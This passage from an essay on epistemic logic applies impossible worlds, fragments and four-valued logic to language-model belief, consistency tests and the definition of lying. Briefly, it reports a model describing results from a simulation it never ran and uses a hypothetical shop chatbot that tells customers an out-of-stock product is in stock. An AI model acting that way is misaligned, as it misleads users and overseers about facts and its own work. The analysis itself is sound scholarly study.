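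*Impossible worlds and partial belief* (Elliott, 2019) raises another problem. Models of credence treat any set of worlds as a proposition, and once we add impossible worlds, most of these propositions are in an important sense inexpressible. For example, if a toy language has three sentences and each world is a list of the sentences true at it, there are eight worlds and so 256 sets of worlds. Only three of those sets consist of exactly the worlds where a given sentence is true, so the agent would have credences in 253 propositions that no sentence in its language expresses.

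### Answering at once and after written reasoning

Bjerring and Skipper propose a test for logical competence that anyone can apply to a chatbot. An agent passes if it can immediately answer "Yes" when asked whether q is true, where q follows trivially from something the agent believes. In their logic, the agent can do this even if it did not believe q beforehand, because the question prompts it to draw the conclusion.

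A language model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to do this. If it writes out its reasoning first, each intermediate conclusion becomes part of the context, and later tokens can depend on it. This resembles replacing a list with a longer one. Rasmussen has to assume that agents do not forget their premises while they reason. Text does stay in a model's context, although the model may not use it.

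The resemblance is limited, partly because nothing in the network marks where one application of a rule ends and the next begins. A single pass through the layers might therefore correspond to no steps or to several. Rasmussen leaves open whether even humans reason by applying rules. A model can also withdraw an earlier claim as it reasons in writing, whereas claims are never removed from Bjerring and Skipper's lists, only added.

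The operator ⟨n⟩ also describes what some chain of reasoning would reach, while a model writes one particular chain, partly at random. Bjerring and Skipper have a second operator for what holds after every chain of up to n steps, but it does not help here because one such chain only repeats what the agent already believes. The agent therefore believes φ after every chain only if it believed φ at the start. To predict whether a model will conclude φ, we would need the probability that it writes a chain that reaches φ.

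One can still estimate how much a model infers without writing out its reasoning. Suppose it has learned that Ana's dentist is Bo and that Bo was born in Lima. An experimenter asks where Ana's dentist was born, first requiring a one-word answer and then allowing written reasoning. The comparison is useful only if the model can state each fact separately and could not have memorised or guessed the answer.

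If the model succeeds only when it writes out its reasoning, it could derive the conclusion but did not yet explicitly believe it. Success with a one-word answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have had the belief already or may have worked it out on the way to the answer, like the people who have to think before they say that 97 is prime.

### How many steps should count for a lie?

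The definition of lying could also limit the steps of reasoning. A speaker would then lie if they communicate σ, want the hearer to believe it, and could reach ¬σ within n steps, though n is hard to choose.

If n is 0, only explicit beliefs count. Marta is sincere when she tells the guest that the museum is open, but Zoe is not lying either. If n is 1, Zoe is lying, because "there is a hen" follows in one step from what she believes. But Marta is then lying too, since the truth also follows in one step from what she believes, so no value of n counts Zoe as lying and Marta as sincere.

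Following Rasmussen and Solaki, one could assume that Zoe's inference takes less effort than modus ponens and limit both women to an amount of effort between the two. This gives the right verdicts for a bad reason, because a speaker does not necessarily believe everything she could have worked out. A well-rested Marta could easily apply modus ponens, and if the conclusion still did not occur to her, she was careless but not dishonest.

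It is better to set n to 0 and treat Zoe's excuse as a factual claim. We have good reason to think the claim false, though logic does not rule it out, because a competent adult who has "there is a hen and the gate is shut" in mind, and is talking about the hen, will not miss the conclusion. The number and difficulty of the steps then serve as evidence, since a speaker is more likely to have made an easier inference.

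On this view, we count steps of reasoning from the moment of speaking, after any reasoning the speaker has already done. Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer that a product is in stock. If it first writes "the stock list shows none left" and accepts this, it has nothing left to infer, and its answer meets the belief condition for lying. If it answers at once and would have needed twenty written steps to find the right entry, it is in Marta's position. A chatbot with the same weights, stock list and customer could therefore lie when it reasons first and make an honest mistake when it does not.

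## Contradictory answers from language models and a logic that tolerates them

Awareness sets, belief bases and impossible worlds let a logician describe an agent that misses a consequence of its beliefs or believes a contradiction. Researchers study how often language models do either by asking a model several logically related questions and comparing the answers.

| Principle | Questions to ask | Answers that break it |
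|---|---|---|
| Closure under equivalence | The same claim in two wordings | Different answers |
| D, in the form Bφ → ¬B¬φ | φ, and separately ¬φ | "Yes" to both |
| Closure under conjunction | φ, ψ, and "φ and ψ" | "Yes" to each part but not to the whole |
| K | φ, φ → ψ, and ψ | "Yes" to the first two but not to ψ |
| Axiom 4 | φ, then "Do you believe that φ?" | "Yes", then "No" |
| Axiom 5 | φ, then "Do you believe that φ?" | No "Yes" to φ, but "Yes" to believing it |

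A "No" is harder to interpret than a "Yes". In Halpern and colleagues' algorithmic knowledge, "No" means only that the agent does not know the sentence. On that reading, a model that answers "No" to both "there is a hen" and "there is no hen" has no opinion about the hen, which D allows. In ordinary English, the two answers contradict each other.

The conjunction test also needs care, because an agent with sensible credences can accept two claims and reject their conjunction, as in the example of the face-down card. If the answers are credences, the credence in "φ and ψ" must be no higher than the credence in either part and no lower than the sum of those two credences minus 1.

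### Telling the failures apart

Suppose a model's context states that it is Tuesday and that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, but the model says the museum is open. It may have missed the consequence, as Marta did. It may have inferred that the museum is closed but also accept that it is open, perhaps because of an old guidebook in its training data. Or it may have picked its words partly at random, and would say "closed" if asked again.

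If a model contradicts itself because it missed a consequence of what it believes, describing its beliefs requires a logic with weaker closure. If it accepts both contradictory sentences, the logic must also do without axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs. Random variation in its answers is not a reason for either change, because the model then has no settled answer for a logic to describe.

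Repeating a question in the same words measures how much of a model's incoherence is random. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did this with Jev, a commercial system that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each possible label X, they asked whether the item's label was X and whether it was not X, which gave 480 pairs of answers. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1, but Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. That is about five times what variation between repeats would produce, so most of the incoherence is systematic.

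Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights, with its written reasoning switched off. When they took the probability of "yes" as the first token of the answer to be the model's credence, the sum of the credences in each pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to state a probability instead, the average difference was 0.122. Asking for a stated probability thus removed more than half of the apparent incoherence.

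With the first-token method, Qwen leaned towards "no" on both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and towards "yes" on both in only about four. Whether it often violates D therefore depends almost entirely on what "no" means. Treated as probabilities, the double "no" answers are incoherent whatever "no" means, because two credences below 0.5 cannot add up to 1.

### Rewording and negation

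In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Gu and Chen tested several strong models on 350 short logic questions and four reformulations of each, such as a double negation, a passive sentence or the contrapositive, which turns "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it answered all five versions correctly.

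| Model | Original question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Passive sentences caused little trouble, but negations caused more. GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered every question correctly in only half of the families with nested negation. One of these questions stacks three negations on "cats are mammals". A person who lost count of them and answered wrongly would still believe that cats are mammals, and the same may be true of the model. The mistake would then be about what the words mean, as in Schwarz's example of a man who knows the temperature in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit.

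Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negation from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions with "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20% because the model was too cautious. It answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in this category and was wrong every time. In these answers, the model missed a consequence rather than contradicting itself, but the consistency score counts both errors the same way. Excluding this category, GPT-5.4 with reasoning got 97.7% of the families right.

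Results for negation pairs have improved too. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's credences in a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. But a good score can be misleading, because a model that always gives one sentence of a pair a credence of 1 and the other 0 is perfectly coherent even if it picks between them at random. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that larger models look more coherent partly because they become more confident in this degenerate way.

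Base models, which have had no posttraining, do badly at logical consistency. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether their next-token predictions fit together logically. It found systematic failures with negation, and larger models satisfied some logical constraints less often than smaller ones.

Richardson and colleagues' method also partly addresses the bridging problem, the gap between the probability of a token and confidence in a claim. A small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Both probabilities are tiny because many words could come next. The method rescales them by an estimate of how many continuations are plausible, which gives 0.58 and 0.001. The rescaled values look more like confidence in the claims, but they still measure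 whether a word is an acceptable continuation, and a false statement can be acceptable in some contexts, such as a nursery rhyme.

### One conversation or several

Whether a model contradicts itself depends largely on whether it can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. One question was whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on a review site, which cannot be more probable than a score of at least 90%.

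They looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that are each fair by the model's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. For example, if a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the fair price for a pair of bets that each return 1 is 1.10, but at most one of them can win. A Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities break one of the basic axioms of probability.

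Filbry and colleagues tried 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule gave a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the same questions within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the open model Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across all their conversations.

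Irrelevant details can also make a model's answers less coherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of forecasts about stock returns by the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee. Adding irrelevant details could raise this profit tenfold.

Consistent answers within a chat do not prove that a model has a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which the model secretly picks something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the model starts with an otter and later switches to a seal, it may never contradict itself, because both animals swim and have fur. The paper calls this kind of switch implicit inconsistency, as opposed to contradicting an earlier statement.

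In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) study whether a model's beliefs change as a conversation proceeds. In most such tests, a model that is bad at the task also looks inconsistent. They avoid this by using multiple-choice questions in which any option the model chooses is correct, so the test measures only whether its belief stays the same as the context grows.

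Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematical text helped. However, models with this training also made more logical errors. Keeping a belief and reasoning well from it are therefore partly separate abilities, much as the logics in the previous sections treat them.

According to *From Drift to Coherence*, a model's internal probabilities fluctuate when someone repeatedly asks it the same multiple-choice question, and extra training on a measure of self-consistency reduces this drift without making the answers less accurate.

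In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions with more than one correct answer. They found that models of that time were consistent in 67% to 82% of cases, but usually still gave substantial probability to answers inconsistent with the ones they chose.

### Missed consequences and new evidence

Early tests of K used a dataset called Leap-of-Thought. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. They scored only cases where a model answered "Yes" to the first two questions. Consistency varied between models and correlated only loosely with size. Success on this test is weak evidence for closure, because a model's training data may state that blackbirds have wings, in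 which case the model doesn't need to infer it.

In another early failure, known as the reversal curse, a model that had learned from its training text that A is B often could not say that B is A when asked. The two sentences are equivalent, so a belief set in the standard logic contains both or neither.

For credences, something like closure should also hold over time. Bayes' rule fixes an agent's new credence in a hypothesis h after it learns evidence e:

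P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) / P(e)

An agent that accepts the numbers on the right but reports a different number on the left has missed a consequence of its own credences. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models depart from this rule, starting from each model's own stated credences.

Chen and colleagues found that the result depends on how the model is given the evidence. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so a correct calculation passes the errors on. Similarly, valid inferences from Mersenne's mistaken belief that a certain number was prime would not have improved his belief set.

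Filbry and colleagues tested how language models update probabilities, using invented proteins so that no model could have seen the problem in training. They gave each model the initial probabilities of eight protein classes, exact rules for six experiments and the results so far, and asked for the new probabilities. Without written reasoning, every model they tried soon drifted far from the right answer. With reasoning, the errors in the simpler version of the task almost vanished, and Gemma 4 did as well as an ideal Bayesian agent at choosing experiments and identifying the protein.

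A harder version of the problem could not be solved exactly on paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a computer simulation, but when it could not run code, it either used crude approximations or reported results from a simulation it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

This fits the account of reasoning in steps. A model that answers immediately often misses consequences it could reach by writing out its reasoning, so these errors don't show that it lacks the relevant rule.

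### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Beliefs about beliefs are the hardest part of the table to test. One could ask a chatbot whether Paris is in France and then whether it believes that Paris is in France. If it answers "Yes" to the first question and then says it is a computer program without beliefs, it fails the test for axiom 4. But it may only be repeating what its developer taught it to say about itself.

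Moore's paradox offers an indirect test of how language models handle contradictions. In Sakama and colleagues' logic, axioms 4 and D together make it impossible to say sincerely, "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) tested twelve models on 200 such sentences. They told each model that a speaker had sincerely made the statement and asked whether what the speaker said made sense. On the whole, the models accepted the paradoxical sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do.

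Zheng and colleagues then had Robin read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. If the worksheet says that a gate is closed, Robin can sensibly read this out and add "but I don't believe that", because reading a sentence aloud does not commit anyone to it. The models' acceptance of the paradoxical sentence rose by 53 percentage points when they wrote out their reasoning and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the models were mostly responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it aloud.

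Zheng and colleagues tested each language model separately as a speaker and as a listener. As speakers, the models said what they believed even when their evidence pointed the other way. Given evidence of rain and a belief that it was dry, they would say only that it was not raining. But as listeners, they judged that a person with the same evidence and belief might say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

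So the models did not judge Robin by asking what they would say in Robin's place. Their written reasoning suggests that they recalled what philosophers have said about the paradox. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts.

This experiment tests what models know about assertion, since the beliefs in it are Robin's. Someone can know that sincere speakers obey axiom 4 without obeying it themselves. Bartsch and colleagues came closer to testing self-knowledge by also having models judge their own consistency. The models were sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident, which one would not expect from an agent that satisfies axioms 4 and 5.

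### Does inconsistency count against having beliefs?

Some definitions of belief require consistency. Ward and colleagues adopt a criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by which a model believes P only if it consistently gives answers that agree with P when asked about P directly. A model whose answer changes with the wording of the question fails this criterion. Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about belief in language models rest on similar evidence.

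People contradict themselves too, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norm that beliefs should fit together applies to them and they violate it. A toaster is arational because the norm does not apply to it. Inconsistent output alone does not show whether a language model is irrational or arational.

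Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a system has beliefs depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, so a state that helps with prediction serves its purpose even if it represents something false. By this argument, a base model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed model of the world.

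Posttraining can turn some of a language model's internal states into beliefs if human raters reward truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of the states' function. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. On this view, the contradictions that Richardson and colleagues found in base models would be no more irrational than contradictions between two books in a library.

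A weak point in this argument is that raters reward what seems true to them, along with brevity, helpfulness and other qualities. A state that produces convincing falsehoods can receive the same reward as one that produces truths. Whether posttraining makes truth the standard therefore depends partly on how the developer does it.

There is also an explanation of the contradictions that favours the sceptics. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* traces them to the way a model combines the views of many authors. Suppose three travel writers mention the same museum:

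| Writer | The city runs the museum | If the city runs it, it closes on Mondays | It closes on Mondays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three writers is consistent, but the majority view, which none of them holds, is inconsistent. A model that learns the most common opinion on each point will violate K in the last row without making a mistake in reasoning. DebateLab@KIT found this pattern in its experiments, and also found that models became much more consistent when they wrote down what followed from their own views and then trained on that text.

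The norm of coherence requires people to revise contradictory beliefs, not to avoid ever having them. Revision is therefore better evidence of belief than consistency alone. Filbry and colleagues' comparison provides some of this evidence, because models mostly followed the rules once their earlier answers were in view. It is not conclusive, since a system with no beliefs could also learn that texts rarely contradict themselves. Smolin and Wilder look for beliefs in what a model does rather than in the consistency of its answers.

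A model could contradict itself about stacked negations and still lie about whether a product is in stock, because the definition of lying mentions only the speaker's belief about σ.

### Four truth values

If the D axiom is dropped from KD45, an agent with one contradictory pair of beliefs believes everything. Language models do not behave like that. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, solved 24% of school mathematics problems without help and 97% when the context contained a correct explanation. The model still solved 96% when the context also contained sentences that contradicted parts of the explanation.

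In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything by a short proof. Let p be "there is a hen" and q be "the moon is made of cheese":

1. Assume p.
2. Assume ¬p.
3. From p, infer "p or q".
4. From ¬p and "p or q", infer q.

The last step relies on ¬p to exclude p, and that is exactly what someone who accepts both cannot assume. Logics that block the proof are called paraconsistent. In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap described one for a computer that has to reason from incomplete and conflicting reports. The computer records separately whether it has been told that a sentence is true and whether it has been told that it is false. This gives four values:

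| Value | Told that it is true | Told that it is false | Value of the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | False |
| False | no | yes | True |
| Both | yes | yes | Both |
| Neither | no | no | Neither |

"Not", "and" and "or" work as they do in Levesque's situations. For example, if φ is Both and ψ is Neither, "φ and ψ" is False, because φ counts as false and ψ does not count as true. A conclusion follows from premises if it counts as true whenever all of them do.

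If p is Both and q is False, then p, ¬p and "p or q" all count as true but q does not, so step 4 fails. The contradiction about the hen therefore does not entail every other claim.

As in Levesque's logic, the price is that modus ponens fails and that even simple tautologies do not always count as true.

### Asking a model to verify and to refute

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) build Belnap's computer with a language model as its source of information. They ask the model, in separate prompts, whether it can verify each atomic sentence and whether it can refute it. The pair of answers becomes the sentence's truth value. For instance, "can verify" with "cannot refute" gives True, and "can verify" with "can refute" gives Both. They ask each question several times and take the majority answer to reduce random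 variation. In their example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492.

A separate program then does the reasoning. It uses AC (analytic containment), a logic related to Belnap's. Step 3 of the proof fails in AC as well, because a conclusion may not introduce new subject matter. AC also allows an "undefined" answer for cases where the model gives no usable reply, but no such case occurred in 14,400 evaluations.

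#### Accuracy and coverage

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two collections of factual questions, using six models from 2024 and 2025. They compared it with simply asking whether an answer was true or false. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of one score for how well a judge identifies true statements and another for how well it identifies false ones. The paired questions raised macro-F1 by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

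However, the score covers only the statements that came out as True or False. The method gave no verdict on those that came out as Both or Neither, so its coverage fell from 100% to about 54%. Much of the gain may come from leaving out hard questions, as Allen and colleagues recognise when they compare the method to a doctor who refers doubtful cases. Testing whether the two prompts add anything else would require comparing them with a single prompt that also lets the model decline to answer.

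The larger models gave Both about 30% of the time and Neither about 11%. Allen and colleagues regard Both as a real inconsistency in the model's knowledge. This may be too strong, because a cooperative model asked to refute a claim may argue against it whatever it believes. In one breakdown by topic, GPT models gave Both for 59% of statements and Neither for almost none, while Claude models gave Both for about 20% and Neither for 30%. This difference could equally reflect the models' knowledge or how readily they carry out the task.

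#### The medication example

The larger demonstration used a knowledge base about medicines, with 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. The program inferred another 712 statements, asked GPT-4o about each, and found 92 contradictions.

The contradictions were between GPT-4o's answers and false rules that Allen and colleagues had deliberately put into the knowledge base, not among GPT-4o's own answers. One false rule was that no benzodiazepine is addictive. From this the program inferred that Valium is not addictive, which GPT-4o refuted. Another 25 contradictions concerned opioids, and 11 concerned beta-blockers for people with asthma. In ordinary logic, any one of them would have implied every other sentence, including that every drug is safe for everyone. Here the 92 contradictions did not spread to unrelated sentences, and they showed which rules needed correcting.

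#### Stability by design

Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoning program remains sound and complete with a language model as its source, meaning that it derives all the conclusions that follow in AC and no others. The proof requires each atomic sentence to have one fixed value. A language model may give different values for the same sentence, so the program stores the first value it obtains and reuses it.

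The stability therefore comes from the store, not the model. Emptying and refilling the store might change some values, but the theorem would still hold for the new ones. The program also works out the values of compound sentences itself. It doesn't need to query the model about "p and q", so the model's own answer could disagree with the program's. The combined system has a belief set with a clear logic, but it doesn't follow that the model does.

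Imposing consistency can make individual answers worse. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes an experiment that took a base model's credences and adjusted them to be coherent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a sentence and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, because making two poor estimates agree sometimes pulled the better one away from the truth. Researchers who look for beliefs in activations also use negation pairs, and they face a similar question about what they can conclude when two numbers agree.

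### Lying with four values

With four values, a speaker explicitly believes σ if σ counts as true for them, and believes ¬σ if σ counts as false. A speaker for whom σ is Both believes each. Keeping the old definition of lying gives a wide notion, on which it is enough that the speaker believes ¬σ. A strict notion adds that the speaker must not also believe σ:

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ E_a ¬σ ∧ ¬E_a σ ∧ I_a E_b σ

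The table assumes that the speaker wants the hearer to believe σ.

| Value of σ for the speaker | Wide definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sincere | Sincere |
| False | Lie | Lie |
| Both | Sincere and a lie | Sincere but conflicted |
| Neither | Bullshit | Bullshit |

Zheng and colleagues discuss a case that could fall in the third row. A woman has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and has crossed it safely many times, but she still steps back because she expects the glass to give way. Suppose she works there as a guide and tells visitors that it is safe. If she believes both that it is safe and that it isn't, she is a liar under the wide definition but not under the strict one. The strict definition seems fairer here, since she is passing on good evidence that she accepts.

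The strict definition also makes "no lie is sincere" true without axiom D. But it gives liars a new excuse, since a salesman who knows that a toaster is unreliable could claim that he also believed the one good review he had read. To reject this excuse, we have to distinguish accepting a claim from being able to argue for it, and the prompts to verify and refute do not clearly separate the two. If we treated the answers to these prompts as beliefs, the GPT models in Allen and colleagues' topic breakdown would have been unable to tell a strict lie about 59% of the statements.

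In KD45, a speaker who intends the hearer to believe σ also intends the hearer not to believe ¬σ. With four truth values, the speaker can aim for Both, where the hearer still believes ¬σ but also comes to believe σ. This describes people who spread doubt about an established fact without needing to fully convince anyone.

However, a single list of four-valued sentences cannot represent every state of mind. If the salesman knows that only one of two toasters has a guarantee but has forgotten which, the sentence "This toaster has a guarantee" has the value Neither for each toaster. "Both toasters have a guarantee" then also has the value Neither, so claiming it counts as bullshit, even though he knows it is false. Representing what he knows requires a set of alternatives, as in Levesque's logic or Zoe's accessible worlds.

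The definition is also hard to apply to a chatbot in practice. Suppose the shop's chatbot has told a customer that a product is in stock. To find the value of that sentence, an experimenter could ask the chatbot to verify the claim and then to refute it. If the shop's instruction to say that everything is in stock remains in the context, the chatbot may follow it in these answers too, or play a salesperson who believes that everything is in stock. If the experimenter removes the instruction, the answers come from a different context, in which the chatbot may not have the beliefs it had when it spoke to the customer.

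## Belief relative to a fragment, a context or a role

Whether a chatbot's answers in one context reveal what it believed in another depends on who or what the believer is. In the definition of lying, the index a in the operator B_a refers to the agent. Zoe's name was enough to identify her as the agent because we had no reason to think her beliefs changed between conversations. But the same weights can produce "it is in stock" in one conversation and "it is sold out" in another, so we have to decide whether a refers to the weights, a single conversation or something else.

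### Several sets of worlds

The 1985 paper in which Fagin and Halpern introduced awareness sets also contains a logic of local reasoning, which treats an agent as a society of minds. Each mind has its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. *Reasoning About Knowledge* gives the example of a politician who believes in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and in large spending increases in another. Similarly, some physicists work with both quantum theory and general relativity although they suspect the two are incompatible. Philosophers call such clusters fragments.

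Zoe's model has one set of accessible worlds. A local-reasoning model gives the agent a collection C(w) of sets of worlds, one set for each fragment:

Bφ is true at w if and only if C(w) contains some set T such that φ is true at every world in T.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, describes a man called Magellan who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west and that the two streets are parallel. Some of the directions he gives rely on the compass bearings and others on the streets being parallel, but he has never had all three beliefs in mind at once. The example is a variant of one in David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Two fragments are enough to represent him:

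| Fragment | World | Apple Street | Banana Street | Parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | u₁ | north–south | east–west | no |
| Parallel streets | u₂ | north–south | north–south | yes |
| Parallel streets | u₃ | east–west | east–west | yes |

Magellan believes that the streets are parallel, because they are parallel in both u₂ and u₃. He also believes that they are not parallel, because they are not parallel in u₁. He does not believe that they both are and aren't parallel, because that is true in no world. As long as every fragment contains at least one world, an agent cannot believe a contradiction. Axiom D therefore holds in the form ¬B⊥ but fails in the form Bφ → ¬B¬φ.

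Axiom K fails as well. In the bearings fragment, Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north–south. In the other fragment, he believes that if Apple Street runs north–south, so does Banana Street. But he doesn't believe in either fragment that Banana Street runs north–south.

An agent who believes φ still believes any ψ that φ entails, because if φ is true throughout some set T, then ψ is true throughout T too. The agent also believes every logical truth. Fagin and colleagues prove that every law of local reasoning follows from these two properties and ordinary propositional logic. Unlike the four-valued logic, this one keeps ordinary truth and falsity inside each world and places conflicting beliefs in different fragments.

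The threshold believer, who believes whatever has a credence of at least 0.75, has the same mixture of closure properties. We can represent it in this logic by putting into C(w) every set of worlds with a total probability of at least 0.75. The logic therefore does not distinguish an agent with a divided mind from one that accepts small risks of error.

Local reasoning can count Zoe as lying and Marta as sincere, which no limit on reasoning steps could do. Zoe believes "there is a hen and the gate is shut" in some fragment, so she believes in the same fragment that there is a hen. Marta may think of the day of the week only when she fills in the hotel register, and of the museum's closing day only when she reads its leaflet. If these beliefs are in separate fragments, she never concludes that the museum is closed today. But if she has both in mind at once and still misses the step, they are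 in one fragment, and local reasoning implies that she believes the museum is closed, because it treats reasoning within a fragment as perfect. It also implies that the student who tosses a coin believes every tautology, and that Mersenne believes his number is composite if any of his fragments includes the rules of arithmetic.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* also describes narrow-minded agents, who in each frame of mind refuse to admit that they have any other. They believe that they are consistent and that they reason perfectly, even when neither is true. A chatbot usually cannot see its other conversations, but unlike these agents, it can still believe that it answers differently in them.

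Suppose a tourist asks Magellan whether the streets are parallel, and he says yes, wanting her to believe him. He believes this in one fragment and its negation in the other, so his answer is both sincere and a lie. To avoid this result, we can write B_aT for what agent a believes in fragment T, and judge each statement by the fragment that guided it. Magellan relied on the belief that the streets are parallel, so he was sincere. Within a single fragment, K, N and D all hold again, and no lie is sincere.

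### Information for a purpose

The logic does not explain what fragments are or when an agent uses each one. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in the 1980s as an account of ordinary belief. Stalnaker argued that all of a person's actions can be rational, each guided by a coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all.

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) starts from the observation that information can be available for one purpose but not another. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized phone books sorted by number. These had the same listings as ordinary phone books, but a hacker could look up a number and find the name of the person to deceive.

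Human memory works in a similar way. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. He immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but he can't answer when someone asks who lives in 23-H. If we say that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to relativise the belief to a situation. They describe an agent with an access table, which lists the information available to the agent in each kind of situation.

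Language models that have learned that A is B but cannot output that B is A resemble Jack. An access table can describe both Jack and these models because it doesn't specify how an agent stores information, or even whether the agent had stored the answer before someone asked. Elga and Rayo want a description that could apply equally to creatures with very different kinds of minds.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) extends the method to credences. In its example, Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Standard decision theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so on that theory Watson is already certain of the answer and the note is worthless to him. Dropping the coherence requirement altogether would allow him to be more confident that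 it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Requiring him to respect only the obvious entailments also fails, because a chain of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that is not obvious, as in Mersenne's multiplication.

Elga and Rayo instead give each row of the access table its own coherent credences. When the agent's attention shifts, the agent moves to other rows, and more obvious logical information becomes available. Schwarz, who blamed the chess player's oversight on a lack of access, doubts that impossible worlds help to explain it, because the player is not imagining a strange situation in which the opponent's bishop cannot move.

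### The objection that fragments fit any behaviour

An access table with a separate row for every question would fit any set of answers, but it would only list them. Elga and Rayo recognise this danger and propose that the rows be fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

Norby raises a more basic objection, that the theory's explanation of behaviour is circular. According to the theory, a person acts as if a belief were true whenever the fragment that contains it is active. But a fragment's being active just means that its beliefs guide what the person does, so the theory amounts to the claim that people act on certain beliefs when they act on them. If psychologists find out what makes people act on a belief, they will be able to predict behaviour without mentioning fragments. Fragments also don't match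 the divisions that psychologists have found in memory. You may remember the capital of Oregon only if someone gives you the letters "Sal", while other facts in the same memory system need quite different cues.

We can test this objection on language models, because an experimenter can restart the same conversation as often as necessary. Suppose we divide the shop chatbot's situations into those with the shop's instruction and those without it, ask some questions in each, and infer a set of beliefs for each from the answers. If the two sets also predict its answers to hundreds of new questions, the division does more than redescribe the answers we already had. If each new question requires another row, Norby is right about that chatbot.

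Norby also objects that appealing to fragments doesn't let us distinguish believing something from going along with it, and prediction does not answer this objection. Suppose a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know that his tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass and call him that too. In this conversation you act as if the tooth were gold, just as Magellan sometimes acts as if the streets were parallel. Pretending raises the same problem. An actor's lines as Hamlet may be coherent and easy to predict, but they do not express a fragment of the actor's beliefs.

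### Who the believer could be

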